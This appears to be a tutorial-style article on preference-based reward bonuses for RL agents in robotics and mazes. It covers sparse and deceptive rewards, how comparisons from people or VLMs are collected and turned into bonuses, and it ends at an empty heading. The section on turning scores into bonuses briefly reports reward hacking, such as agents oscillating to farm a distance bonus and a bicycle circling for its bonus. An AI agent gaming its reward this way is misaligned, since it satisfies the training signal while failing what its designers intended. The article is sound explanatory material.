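# Preference-based reward bonuses for robots and maze navigation with sparse or deceptive rewards

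## What a preference-based bonus is

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts in an environment such as a maze, a video game or a simulated kitchen. After each action it receives a number from the environment, called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program so that it collects more reward next time. A preference-based bonus is extra reward, added only during training, that comes from judgments about which of two attempts is better. Researchers use it when the environment's own reward arrives too rarely to learn from, or when an easy substitute for that reward leads the program away from the goal.

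A learning algorithm treats a bonus like any other reward. If the bonus for hints is large enough, the program earns the most reward by collecting them. A bonus can therefore change what the program is learning to do, as well as how fast it learns. Both effects matter, and either can occur without the other.

### A small maze

The maze below illustrates the terms. S is the start, E is the exit, D is a dead end, # is a wall, and a dot is open floor.

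```
. . . . . . .
. # # # # # .
. # # # # # .
S . . . D # E
```

The agent is the program that moves through the maze. A state is the agent's situation at one moment, which here is the square it stands on, so the maze has 17 states. An action is a move up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. An episode is one attempt, from the start until the agent reaches the exit or runs out of time.

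The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor, usually written γ. If the steps give rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … In this maze γ is 0.95, so each step of delay reduces a reward by 5%.

The task reward is the reward that the environment gives. Here it is 1 for stepping onto the exit, which ends the episode, and 0 for every other step. The shortest route takes 12 steps (3 up, 6 across and 3 down). Its reward comes after eleven steps of delay, so the discounted return from the start is 0.95¹¹, or about 0.57, which is the most any policy can get from the task reward. An agent that first walks the 4 steps into the dead end and comes back needs 20 steps, for a return of about 0.38, and an agent that stays in the dead end gets 0.

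### Sparse and deceptive rewards

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, distinguishes two problems with rewards. A reward can be wrong, so that maximising it produces something its designer did not want. Or it can be right but hard to learn from, because it is zero for almost all states and actions. A task reward of this kind is called sparse, and it makes most attempts look equally bad. In the maze, an agent that sits in the dead end and an agent that turns back one step before the exit both score 0.

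Suppose episodes last 12 steps, which leaves no room for a detour, and an untrained agent moves at random. It needs 12 correct moves in a row, each with a one-in-four chance, so it finds the exit about once in 17 million episodes. A longer time limit improves the odds, but they fall very quickly as the exit moves further away. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) analyses a similar grid with a limit of 13 steps, for agents that usually take the action they currently rate best and occasionally a random one. The number of samples these agents need grows like the number of actions raised to the power of the number of steps.

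Robots face the same problem. In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) tasked a simulated robot arm with putting an object on a particular shelf, and rewarded it only when the object was there. PPO, a standard learning algorithm, trained for a billion frames without receiving a single reward.

The natural response to sparse reward is to reward the robot for getting closer to its goal. Ecoffet and colleagues describe a household robot on its way to a coffee machine. Reward for reaching the machine is sparse, while reward for straight-line nearness is plentiful but may be deceptive, meaning that local improvements lead away from the best policy, for example into a dead end beside the machine. *Go-Explore* (2019) ranks deceptive problems as harder than sparse ones because their feedback is misleading rather than missing.

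The little maze is deceptive in this way. The start is 6 squares from the exit in a straight line, and the dead end is 2. The correct route first leads away from the exit, to 6.7 squares at the top left corner, and the agent doesn't get as close to the exit as the dead end is until its tenth step. If the agent gets more reward for ending an episode closer to the exit, small improvements lead it right, into the dead end, and from there every small change of policy lowers its reward.

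*Keeping Your Distance* (Trott, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) tested this kind of reward in a larger maze with continuous movement. The agents trained with PPO and received more reward the closer they finished to the goal. They kept learning to use a corridor at the top of the maze and reached the goal in none of five runs. With the plain 1-or-0 reward, a method that relabels failed attempts as successes at reaching wherever they ended found the goal in only one run of five. The distance reward was still highest for finishing at the goal, so a perfect optimiser would have solved the maze, but these agents got stuck while learning.

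The placement of bonuses can matter more than their number. In the 13-step grid, small one-time bonuses of 1/26 for squares along the route make the task much easier for an agent that explores at random. Bonuses that draw the agent off the route can leave the task about as hard as it was without them.

### From comparisons to a bonus

Preference-based methods start from comparisons, which are easier for people to give than a reward formula. In each comparison, an annotator picks the better of two states, clips or whole attempts. The annotator may be a person, a scripted rule or a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and produces text.

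Suppose that in the maze, attempt A walks four steps right and stops in the dead end, while attempt B goes up three, right one, and stops there. Both have a task return of 0, so the task reward does not rank one above the other, but an annotator's comparison can. The ranking depends on how the annotator judges progress. B has 8 steps left to the exit and A has 16, but in a straight line A is 2 squares away and B nearly 6. An annotator who follows the corridors prefers B, while one who goes by nearness in the picture prefers A, and the bonus then favors the dead end again.

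The maze experiment in *PB$^2$* (2025) avoids the problem by using a scripted annotator. Its answers are based on a handcrafted reward that rises along the correct corridors, rather than on straight-line distance, on the assumption that a person who knows the maze would judge that way. This assumption is plausible, but the experiment provides little evidence about annotators who misread the maze.

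A comparison covers only one pair, but the agent needs a signal at every step. So the method fits a model that gives each state or step a number, called the preference score, which tends to be higher for the preferred item in each pair. A bonus is any reward added to the task reward during training to guide learning, and a preference-based bonus is one that a program computes from the preference score.

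The same score can be turned into quite different bonuses. One option is to add the score, multiplied by a weight, to the agent's reward at every step. Another is to reward only changes in the score, using the form for which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that the optimal policies stay the same. The choice matters because an agent can exploit some bonuses. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested a bonus that rewarded every step nearer to the goal and deducted nothing for steps away from it. An agent can collect that bonus indefinitely by going back and forth, and none of their 20 runs with it learned the task. Their signal was a measured distance, with no annotator involved, but a preference score used in the same way would leave the same loophole. When an agent scores highly on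 the training reward without doing what its designers intended, this is usually called reward hacking.

The whole procedure is a loop of five steps.

1. The agent acts. It makes a batch of attempts with its present policy, and the program stores them.
2. The program picks pairs from the store and shows them to the annotator, as single images, short clips or whole attempts.
3. The annotator compares each pair and names the better one. Many set-ups also accept "no preference".
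4. The model behind the preference score trains on all the comparisons so far, so the scores change.
5. The agent trains on the task reward plus the guidance, and the loop returns to step 1 with the new policy.

In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) run roughly this loop on simulated robot arms. Their agent first explores without guidance to collect images. A VLM then compares random pairs of these images, in batches of 20 pairs, using a one-line description of the goal. Each time the score changes, the program recalculates the bonus on the agent's stored experience so that the agent does not keep learning from outdated values.

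These steps are repeated because early attempts in the maze rarely get past the first few squares, so comparisons between them give no reliable information about the far corridor. Some researchers, however, collect comparisons and train the score only once. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) collected 350 human comparisons of simulated off-road drives, trained the score on them and froze it before the agent's training began. This was possible because existing controllers supplied the drives, so the annotators did not have to wait for the agent to produce something worth comparing.

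Step 4 can also vary. *Preference-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses no separate model of the score. Instead, the program keeps a set of preferred attempts. In each round of training, it first updates the agent on the task reward, then updates it again to pull it towards the states those attempts visited. This is why step 5 uses the broader term "guidance" instead of "bonus".

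The parts of the loop date from different decades. In the 1990s, programmers wrote the extra reward by hand, a practice that Trott and colleagues trace to Matarić in 1994 and to Ng and colleagues. A well-known failure from those years is a simulated bicycle that collected its bonus by riding in circles. In the 2000s, the signal began to come from a person watching the agent. For example, *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) trained agents on a human trainer's praise and blame. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduced deep networks that learn from comparisons. VLMs have replaced the human annotator only recently. In *RL-VLM-F* (2024), a model such as Gemini or GPT-4 Vision describes how well each of two images achieves the goal, then picks one.

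### Adding to the task reward, or replacing it

Much of the work in that history learns a reward from human or machine judgements and trains the agent on that reward alone, rather than adding it to the task reward as a bonus. If R is the task reward and H the learned score, an agent with a bonus trains on something like R + weight × H, whereas an agent with a replacement reward trains on H. People often cite papers on replacement rewards as precedents for bonuses because the two methods share steps 1 to 4 of the loop and differ only in step 5.

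The word "shaping" adds to the confusion because it has two meanings. Knox and Stone, in *Training a Tetris Agent via Interactive Shaping*, point out that it comes from animal training, where it means reinforcing successively better approximations of a behaviour. In reinforcement learning, it more often means combining an extra signal with the environment's reward. Their Tetris agent is shaped only in the animal-training sense, because it ignores the task reward.

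Suppose the annotator in the maze judges by straight-line distance to the exit, and the preference score is highest in the dead end. If that score replaces the task reward, an agent that stays in the dead end is maximizing its training reward, and further training will not move it. If the score is added as a bonus, the agent still receives 1 for reaching the exit. A badly designed bonus can outweigh that 1, but because the task reward remains in the sum, one can calculate whether it does. Policy invariance, meaning that a bonus leaves the set of optimal policies for the task reward unchanged, also presupposes a task reward. An experimenter who trains on H alone may test the agent against a hidden task reward afterwards, but that test shows how good H was as an objective, not whether it was safe as a hint.

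Using only a learned reward made sense for Christiano and colleagues, who wanted to teach behaviours for which nobody could write a reward. But where a task reward exists, replacing it discards useful information. In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, Knox and Stone (2010) describe human feedback as "informationally rich yet flawed" and the task reward as "poor yet flawless". The task reward is flawless by definition because it determines which behaviour counts as optimal. Their earlier agents learned quickly from human feedback alone, but in some cases levelled off below agents that had learned from the task reward alone, so Knox and Stone combined the two.

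*RL-VLM-F* has been used both as a replacement reward and as a bonus. It was designed to supply a reward where none existed, but Müller and Kudenko added the sparse task reward to its output so that they could compare it fairly with their own method. Their results for *RL-VLM-F* are therefore results for a bonus, unlike the original ones.

*Self-Supervised Online Reward Shaping in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) is a less obvious case, because its title calls the method shaping but the agent trains on a learned reward in place of the sparse one. The method uses the sparse reward, instead of an annotator, to rank whole attempts, and a model learns a denser reward that should rank them the same way. The paper deliberately replaces the sparse reward, arguing that the effects of a potential-based bonus can be "learned away" over time. If the learned reward puts every attempt in the right order,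 the best attempt stays best. However, that guarantee depends on how well the model fits, and the task reward is no longer in the sum to compensate for a poor fit.

Even a paper that adds a preference score to the environment's reward may not be evidence about sparse rewards. When Nayak and colleagues added their human score with a weight of 0.2, the share of drives that reached the goal without a collision rose from 67.5% to 77.5%. But the environment already rewarded progress towards the goal and penalized passing close to obstacles, and the agent reached the goal two times in three without the human score. The experiment therefore tests whether preferences can refine a policy that mostly works, not whether they can help an agent that has never reached the goal.

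## Deciding whether the task needs a bonus, and what counts as the objective

Comparisons take annotators' time, and a bonus can change what the agent learns, so it is worth checking first that the agent fails without one. It can fail because it never finds the reward, or because it settles on a poor way of earning reward. Each failure has its own test that doesn't need an annotator.

### Testing for sparsity

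The test for sparsity is to run the untrained policy for many episodes and count the successes. If it succeeds in a fraction p of them, the first success takes 1/p episodes on average, or 10,000 episodes when p is 1 in 10,000. At that rate, about 37% of runs will have no successes after 10,000 episodes, and 5% will have none after 30,000. Zero successes in 10,000 episodes is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the true rate could be as high as 3 in 10,000.

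Whether such a rate is too low depends on how many episodes can be run. A simulator that runs a million episodes overnight will produce about 100 successes, which may be enough to learn from, but a real robot arm that needs a minute per attempt will take about a week to produce its first success.

The rate also depends on the time limit. The small maze's rate of one success in 17 million episodes was for a limit of 12 steps. That maze is one long corridor, and without a limit, random movement reaches the exit after 504 steps on average. With a limit of 500 steps, about 63% of untrained episodes succeed, so the small maze doesn't need a bonus if episodes are longer. Longer episodes help less in bigger mazes, because the average time grows roughly with the square of the corridor's length.

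Robots often start with a policy that does better than random movement. In *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026) improved policies that had already learned from demonstrations. One was π₀, a large pretrained model that turns camera images and instructions into robot actions. On the four simulated tasks they chose for it, π₀ succeeded in 10–30% of attempts before any reinforcement learning. An agent like this already has successes to learn from, though it may learn slowly.

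A further check is whether the reward affects the agent's performance. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) tested this with agents that learn only from recorded attempts. Every reward in the recordings was replaced with zero or with the average reward, and the agents were trained as usual. On one set of recordings of a simulated hopping robot, the agent scored 1,152 with the true rewards and 1,193 with the constant ones. In a medium-sized maze, its score fell from 135 to 31. A good result on the hopping robot would therefore be weak evidence that a learned preference score works, because the algorithm does well there without a useful reward. The maze is a fair test because performance there depends on the reward.

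### Testing for deception

The test for deception is to train the agent until its behaviour stops changing, then compare its policy with the best one known. This reference policy can come from a path planner, a scripted controller or a person's demonstration. Without one, it is hard to tell whether the agent is stuck in a local optimum or has done as well as the task allows.

Trott and colleagues call a local optimum stable if every policy in some neighbourhood of it ends up there when training continues. In practice, runs with different random seeds keep finishing at the same local optimum. *Reward Inflation* (2026) turns this idea into a rule for an agent crossing a slippery 8-by-8 grid, with a goal worth 0.25 near the start and a goal worth 1 in the far corner. A run counts as trapped if the final policy reaches the lesser goal more often than the greater one over 1,000 evaluation episodes.

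The reference policy should also be scored on the training reward. If it scores higher than the agent's final policy, the agent got stuck while learning. If it scores lower, the reward favours the wrong behaviour, and better exploration will only help the agent find that behaviour sooner.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Policies with Soft Self-Generated Guidance*, built a grid maze with a deceptive task reward. An apple in a nearby room is worth 2, and a treasure in a more distant room is worth 10. The episode ends as soon as the agent collects either, so an agent that always takes the apple never explores beyond it. They ran five standard methods eight times each. Four never learned to fetch the treasure and at best settled on the apple. The fifth, which added a bonus for rarely visited places, reached the treasure, but it learned unsteadily and spent much of its time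 in empty parts of the maze. Their method, which trains a team of agents to go to different places, found the treasure without spending as much time in those empty parts.

With a discount factor γ of 0.95, the treasure is worth less than the apple if it takes more than 31 extra steps to reach. An agent that settles on the apple is then maximizing its objective correctly, and the remedy is a higher γ.

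In other mazes the deception comes from a reward added to help, like the distance-to-goal reward in the point maze of Trott and colleagues. They repeated that test with a simulated four-legged "ant" that had to walk round a U-shaped wall, and it got stuck behind the wall in all five runs.

They also found a trap in a task without walls. An agent moves over a 13-by-13 grid of pixels and switches them on or off to copy a picture, and its reward falls with each pixel that differs from the target. It can finish without ever making the picture worse. But an untrained agent switches pixels at random, and most random switches are wrong, so it quickly learns to leave the pixels alone. Training an agent revealed this problem, which they would have missed by only checking a map for dead ends.

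Colas, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling MAP-Elites to Deep Neuroevolution*, built two more tasks that can trap methods that vary a policy at random and move towards the variants that score best. In one, a humanoid earns reward for moving forward but faces a U-shaped wall. In the other, an ant in a closed maze earns more reward the nearer it is to the goal, but a dead end lies in the direction of the goal. The method that pursued only reward got stuck in both.

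These mazes are now standard tests, and newer work keeps their basic design. *The Courage to Stop* (2025) uses a point maze with a straight-line distance reward and several dead ends, and plots where the agent finished in the last 50 episodes of each run. A cluster of points in a dead end shows that the agent got trapped there, which an average score might not show. The paper's modified agent, which learns to end unpromising episodes early, avoided the dead ends and reached the target without an annotator's help.

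### What to try without an annotator

Several methods address the same two problems using only the agent's own experience. They are natural baselines for a preference-based bonus, but each depends on an assumption that may not hold in a given task.

Novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley proposed in 2008, ignores the reward and selects policies for doing something new. The experimenter first chooses a description of behaviour, such as the position where an attempt ends. The novelty of an attempt is its average distance from the k most similar attempts so far:

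novelty = (1/k) × (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ)

The program keeps the most novel policies, changes them slightly at random, and repeats. In the small maze, a policy that ends in the dead end soon stops being novel, while one that gets a little further up the other corridor is still novel.

Segal and Sipper (2022), in *Adaptive Combination of a Genetic Algorithm and Novelty Search for Deep Neuroevolution*, explain why this helps in a maze with a pocket between the agent and the exit. An evolutionary method that follows a distance reward discards any variant that backs out of the pocket, because doing so lowers its score. It can escape only if a single random change makes the agent go round the obstacle and on towards the exit. Novelty search already counts getting round the corner as progress. But once it has found the exit, it does little to favour faster routes, because reaching the exit is no longer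 new. Segal and Sipper therefore let part of the population pursue reward and part pursue novelty, and enlarged the novelty part whenever the best score stopped improving.

In the experiments of Colas and colleagues, novelty alone got the ant out of its trap, because a closed maze contains only so many new places. It did poorly with the humanoid, which could keep finding new places in open space without moving forward. An equal mix of reward and novelty got the humanoid round the wall but left the ant stuck, because the ant has to move away from the goal for a long stretch, where the two signals conflict. Alternating between reward and novelty worked in both tasks. Adding a preference-based bonus with a fixed weight also mixes two signals, so the task's own distance reward can cancel the bonus.

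Tang, Chakrabarty and Paulson (2024) point out in *BEACON* that novelty search assumes the distance between two behaviours is meaningful. They add that the usual evolutionary versions need too many trials when each trial is expensive. Colas and colleagues' method ran 10,030 episodes for each new policy, which is too many for a physical robot.

Hindsight experience replay, which relabels failed attempts as successes at reaching wherever they ended, takes less work. The agent learns to reach many places and, with luck, the exit becomes one of them. This assumes that skill at reaching those places carries over to the real goal. It did in Trott and colleagues' pixel task, where the agent learned quickly. In the ant maze, three of five runs eventually found the goal but never became reliable, probably because the agent mostly practised reaching places on the wrong side of the wall.

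Count-based and curiosity bonuses add a reward for exploring. The count-based bonus in the apple maze was λ/√N, where N is the number of visits to that part of the maze and λ is a weight, so after 100 visits the bonus is a tenth of its first value. Curiosity bonuses reward the agent where a separate model predicts badly. Both are based on the assumption that unfamiliar places are worth visiting, so they waste exploration when most of those places are irrelevant. A curiosity bonus found the goal in two of five runs in the ant maze, and a related method never found it in the point maze. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) provides a useful test of such bonuses by running the same algorithm with and without the bonus in an open maze, a U-shaped one, a double U and one with scattered obstacles. Failure in the open maze would suggest that distance is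 the problem, and failure only in the others would suggest that the walls are.

The newest of these approaches learns a dense reward from success signals alone. Tsao and colleagues sort past episodes into successes and failures, and train a classifier to tell which group a state and action came from. If f is the probability it gives to "success", the agent receives

task reward + λ × log(f / (1 − f))

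with the logarithm cut off at ±β. A step that is equally common in both groups adds nothing, and one with f = 0.9 adds about 2.2λ if β allows it.

Tsao and colleagues prove that this bonus preserves the task's optimum when every action always has the same effect and the program counts visits exactly. If a policy fails where success was possible, there is a last step at which it matched a recorded success, and from there it could have copied the rest of that success. The steps it took instead matched no success, so each received the lowest possible bonus, −λβ. The copied steps would have received at least as much, plus the 1 for finishing, so the failing policy cannot be the best one. The argument does not hold in a slippery maze, where a risky move that once worked by luck would still count as progress.

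The results are strong for robots that sometimes succeed. On a real arm, the agent passed 80% success on three tasks, including two where training on the task reward alone made no progress. With π₀, it reached 90% success in about half as many steps. But if there are no recorded successes, every step gets the same −λβ, so the bonus favors no step over another. Tsao and colleagues also tried training from scratch with 200 successful demonstrations. Their method learned two simulated tasks, but an older imitation method that ignored the task reward did equally well.

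Comparisons can add information here. In the small maze, attempt A stops in the dead end and attempt B stops partway along the correct route. Success signals count both as failures, and relabelling counts both as successes at reaching different squares. Novelty depends on which squares earlier attempts reached. An annotator who knows the maze can rank B above A before any attempt has succeeded, but one who judges by straight-line distance would rank A higher, the same error that the deceptive reward makes.

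Once the agent succeeds regularly, an annotator can add less. Tsao and colleagues' reward led to higher success rates than one from a VLM that estimated progress from video frames. This is only indirect evidence about comparisons, since the VLM did not choose between attempts. Still, it suggests trying success signals first whenever the sparsity test finds more than a few successes.

### Aid or part of the objective

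If the agent does need help, the next decision is whether the annotators' comparisons are only an aid to learning or part of the objective. A simple test is to imagine an agent that completes the task as well as possible but ignores the annotators' preferences. If nobody would object to this agent, the comparisons are only there to speed up learning, and the bonus built from them should be policy-invariant. If somebody would object, the task reward omits something people care about, and the comparisons are part of the objective.

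Shin and colleagues give an example of the second kind, using a maze with a fixed goal and a region in the middle that the supervisor did not want the robot to enter. The program selected 25 pairs of recorded movements for comparison, choosing those on which the scores from several copies of its score model differed most. The resulting policy took a longer route and reached the goal without entering the region. The evidence is a picture of the routes, with no count of how often the robot stayed out, but it shows that a few comparisons can express this kind of preference.

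Their agent trained on the learned score alone, so no task reward conflicted with the annotator's wish. Suppose instead that the agent receives 1 for reaching the goal, and that the direct route through the region takes 12 steps and the detour takes 20. With γ at 0.95, as in the small maze, the returns are again about 0.57 and 0.38. A policy-invariant bonus is designed not to change which policy is optimal, so the direct route stays optimal. The bonus may keep the agent out of the region early in training, but an agent that learns the task perfectly will go through it, against the annotator's wish.

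Without discounting, both routes have a return of 1 and both are optimal. The bonus may then steer the agent to the detour, but it is not guaranteed to.

To respect the wish, the designer has to change the objective, for example by adding a penalty for entering the region. If the direct route enters it on the sixth step, the penalty must be more than about 0.25 for the detour to score higher. If the agent should still cross the region when the detour is blocked, the penalty must also stay below about 0.74, because above that, staying at the start scores higher than reaching the goal. The annotator's comparisons of the two routes show only that the penalty should be above the lower figure. To learn whether it should stay below the upper one, someone has to ask the annotator whether crossing the region is better than never reaching the goal.

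A single project can need comparisons both to change the objective and to guide learning. The penalty for the region then belongs in the objective, and a separate bonus can guide the agent towards the goal without changing the new objective's optimum. This only works if the annotators answer separate questions, such as "which attempt is closer to finishing?" and "which attempt stays out of the region better?". If they just pick the better attempt, one score will contain both judgements. A method that preserves the task optimum will then prevent the preference for avoiding the region from changing that optimum, while a method that adds the score to the objective will also make closeness to finishing part of the objective.

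## Collecting comparisons when early attempts all fail

A comparison is most useful when one attempt has clearly got further than the other. An untrained agent hardly gets anywhere, so its attempts look much the same, yet it depends on comparisons for the guidance it needs to get further. *SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "bootstrapping paradox".

In the small maze, an agent that moves at random for 12 steps finishes beyond the top left corner in about 8% of attempts, and within 4 squares of the exit in fewer than 1 in 1,000. If the program pairs attempts at random, both finish beyond the corner in about one pair in 170, so the preference score for the rest of the route is a guess.

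Most of the methods below train the agent on the preference score alone, with no task reward. They are still good evidence about how to collect comparisons for a bonus, because an agent with a sparse task reward faces the same difficulty: at first, it gets almost nothing but the bonus.

### Images, clips or whole attempts

In *RL-VLM-F*, the program picks single images at random from everything the agent has seen so far, and the VLM compares them. This works when a single image shows how far the task has progressed, such as how far a drawer is open.

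The same experiments show why it helps to compare images instead of rating them. In one variant, the VLM rated each image from 0 to 1. On the drawer task, the model trained on these ratings predicted 0 everywhere, probably because the VLM had given most images a 0. The ratings had become another sparse reward, whereas comparisons can still rank one failed attempt above another.

A single image does not show movement, however. In *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muslimani and Taylor (2025) asked people to judge 50-step clips, about two seconds long, of a simulated pendulum that had to swing up and balance. An image of the pole pointing upwards would not show whether it was balancing or spinning past.

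Whole attempts show annotators everything the agent did, but they take longer to watch than clips, and the resulting preferences are harder to use. If an agent climbs to the top left corner of the maze and then walks back, an annotator may still prefer that attempt to one in which the agent never left the start. That preference doesn't indicate which half of the attempt was good. Clips can separate the two halves, which is useful early on, when a failed attempt may contain one good stretch.

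*RL-VLM-F* also used easier starting conditions than most robots face. Three of its seven tasks came from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. In these, the gripper started close to the object, the camera pointed at the object, and the simulator made the arm transparent to avoid distracting the VLM. Random movement is more likely to shift an object that is already close, so these results don't show that random pairs of images are enough when the arm starts further away.

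### Which pairs to ask about

Random pairs waste questions on attempts that look alike. A common alternative is to choose the pairs whose answers would teach the score model most. The program trains several copies of the model and uses each one to predict the annotator's answer. For each pair it then calculates

information gain = uncertainty of the average prediction − average uncertainty of the copies

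Suppose one copy gives attempt A a 90% chance of being preferred and another gives it 10%. The average is 50%, which has an uncertainty of 1 bit, while each copy alone has 0.47 bits, so the gain is 0.53 bits. If both copies predict 50%, the gain is zero. Bıyık, in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, reports that choosing questions this way was ten times as data-efficient as earlier methods. He also recommends choosing each batch for variety, since the highest-scoring pairs are often near-duplicates of each other.

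The calculation assumes that the annotator will answer, but the copies may disagree about a pair because nobody could tell the two attempts apart. Wu and colleagues therefore multiply the information gain by the estimated probability that the VLM answers. A pair with a gain of 0.53 and a 10% chance of an answer scores 0.05, so it ranks below a pair with a gain of 0.2 and an 80% chance, which scores 0.16. A small network estimates the probability from the VLM's own encoding of the images, and it keeps learning from which questions the VLM answers.

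In a test on the task of opening a drawer, a simulated annotator copied the average error and abstention rates of five VLMs. Random pairs led to 14% success at the end of training, and pairs chosen for information gain led to 21%. Choosing pairs only by how likely the annotator was to answer led to 70%, and combining this with information gain led to 81%. Success varied widely between runs, so the gap between 70% and 81% is uncertain.

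Another limitation of the set-up is that the simulated annotator answered more often when two attempts differed more in true reward, so the pairs likely to get an answer were, by construction, also the pairs that differed in progress. With real images, an arm waving on the left looks quite different from an arm waving on the right, but neither attempt makes progress.

A smaller test used a real VLM. To reach 30% success on the drawer task, random selection needed 1,640 questions and the new selection needed 960. The numbers of usable answers were close, at 729 and 676, so the saving came almost entirely from asking fewer questions that the VLM declined to answer.

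*SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) chooses pairs of clips by movement. It first keeps the pairs in which the gripper's positions are least tightly clustered, because a robot that barely moves gives the annotator nothing to judge. From these, it selects the pairs whose two clips differ most in their main direction of movement. In the maze, this rule would match attempt A, which goes right, into the dead end, with attempt B, which goes up. It would skip a pair of attempts that both shuffle around the start.

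### Abstentions and wording

An annotator who has to choose between two equally bad attempts will guess, and the score model will learn from the guess. Most set-ups therefore allow a third answer, but use it differently. *RL-VLM-F* discards the pair when the VLM reports uncertainty or no difference. Muslimani and Taylor's participants could answer "equally preferable", and that answer trains the score model to give both clips the same total score.

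Each rule suits its annotator. A person's judgment that two attempts stuck at the start are equally good is information about the attempts, whereas a VLM may miss a difference that exists. Bıyık found that giving people an "about the same" option made learning more data-efficient and the system easier to use.

Wu and colleagues measured how often VLMs abstain and how often they are right. They took pairs of frames from a single demonstration of a task, varied the gap between the frames, and put the question to five VLMs with instructions to be cautious. The averages over up to four tasks were:

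| Frames between the two images | No answer | Correct, when the VLM answered |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 75.9% | 61.5% |
| 6–10 | 70.5% | 84.9% |
| 11–20 | 67.4% | 97.1% |
| 21–30 | 48.3% | 99.2% |
| 31 or more | 28.3% | 99.7% |

When frames were harder to tell apart, the VLMs answered fewer questions and got a larger share of their answers wrong. Out of 100 questions about nearly identical frames, they answered about 24 and got about 9 of those wrong. Out of 100 about the most distant frames, they answered about 72 and got almost all of them right.

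These figures are probably too favourable for early training. In a demonstration, later frames normally show more progress, so frames that look very different usually differ in progress too. Two frames from failed attempts can look very different when neither is closer to the goal, and the test does not measure how often a VLM still picks a winner in such cases.

The wording of the prompt also affects the answers. *RL-VLM-F* first asks the VLM to describe the two images, then gives it back its own description and asks it to reply 0 for the first image, 1 for the second, or −1 for neither. Only the line that describes the goal changes from task to task. Using a single stage instead lowered success on three of four tasks.

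Wu and colleagues started from this wording and found two faults. The VLM was partly influenced by the order of the images, for example favouring the later one, and it sometimes attributed details of one image to the other. They changed the wording so that the VLM analyses each attempt separately before comparing them. With the new wording and the cautious instructions, 92.3% of the answers were correct.

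The description of the goal can also build in a wrong measure of progress. For a task in which a robot sweeps a cube into a hole, *RL-VLM-F* told the VLM that the goal was to minimize the distance between the cube and the hole. That distance is a good measure of progress on an open table, but in the small maze the same wording would lead the VLM to favour the dead end.

People also need instructions for comparing failed attempts. Muslimani and Taylor told their participants that the pole should first build up momentum, so the clip with the higher swing was better even if neither was good. They added that a pole spinning rapidly in full circles was usually worse than one that barely moved. Such advice lets participants answer early comparisons, but it leaves the experimenter rather than the participant to decide what counts as progress. If the advice is wrong, every participant will make the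 same mistake.

### Getting better attempts to compare

Choosing attempts carefully helps only if the stored attempts include some worth comparing. Other methods therefore change how the agent acts before the first question or between questions.

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) starts with a phase that needs no annotator. The agent trains on a reward for reaching varied states, which keeps it from just making small movements near the start. After this phase, the annotator compares clips of the agent's behaviour. The score model learns from the answers, the agent trains on the score, and these two steps repeat. Many later methods use the same opening phase, including *SENIOR*, where it lasts 9,000 steps.

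Varied attempts don't always make progress, though. Variety would probably be enough in the small maze, because it has only 17 squares, but a robot arm can reach a great many positions without touching the drawer.

Muslimani and Taylor use poor attempts as training data. Their method, called SDP, works in four steps before the usual loop begins.

1. A random policy acts for 50,000 steps, and the program records them.
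2. The program labels every recorded step with the lowest reward the environment can give, and trains the score model to predict that label.
3. The agent receives the same recordings as experience, then acts and trains for a while, which changes its behaviour.
4. The annotator compares clips of the new behaviour only, so nobody spends time judging the random recordings.

The score model thus starts out rating aimless behaviour as bad, so the first answers can help distinguish better attempts. Muslimani and Taylor added SDP to four preference-learning methods and tested them on nine simulated tasks with a scripted annotator. SDP significantly improved performance in 23 of the 36 combinations and did not significantly harm it in the others. With the same number of answers, adding SDP raised *PEBBLE*'s success rate from 10% to 66% on a hammering task (7,500 answers) and from 4% to 36% on a drawer-opening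 task (1,000 answers). SDP also beat *PEBBLE* in a study with 16 people.

The labels are reasonable only if the attempts are poor. When Muslimani and Taylor used recordings from a fully trained agent, the method failed. This is a risk for robots that start from a pretrained policy such as π₀, which succeeds in some attempts from the outset. Labelling all its attempts as worthless would teach the score model that successful steps are as bad as the rest.

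*SENIOR* guides exploration throughout training. Its program estimates how densely each gripper position occurs in the preference data and how densely it occurs in the agent's experience. The agent gets a bonus that rises with the ratio

density in the preference data / density in the agent's experience

A position that is four times as common in the preference data as in the agent's experience has a ratio of 4, and the ratio falls as the agent visits it more often. The program scales the bonus to between 0 and 1, multiplies it by a weight that starts at 0.1 and shrinks, and adds it to the preference score. On a robot door-locking task, the agent was concentrating on the area around the lock within 200,000 steps.

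Ni and colleagues tested the whole method on six Meta-World tasks with a scripted annotator that gave 250 or 1,000 answers per task. Adding it to *PEBBLE* raised average success from 53% to 86%. Adding it to MRN, a method that also adjusts the score according to how well the agent learns from it, raised average success from 54% to 97%. Pair selection and guided exploration each helped when used alone. On a real arm, the finished policy from the MRN version opened a door in 85% of 20 trials, compared with 55% for the best rival. But those policies had trained in simulation, so the trials don't show that the comparisons could be collected on a robot.

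### Starting with a rough reward

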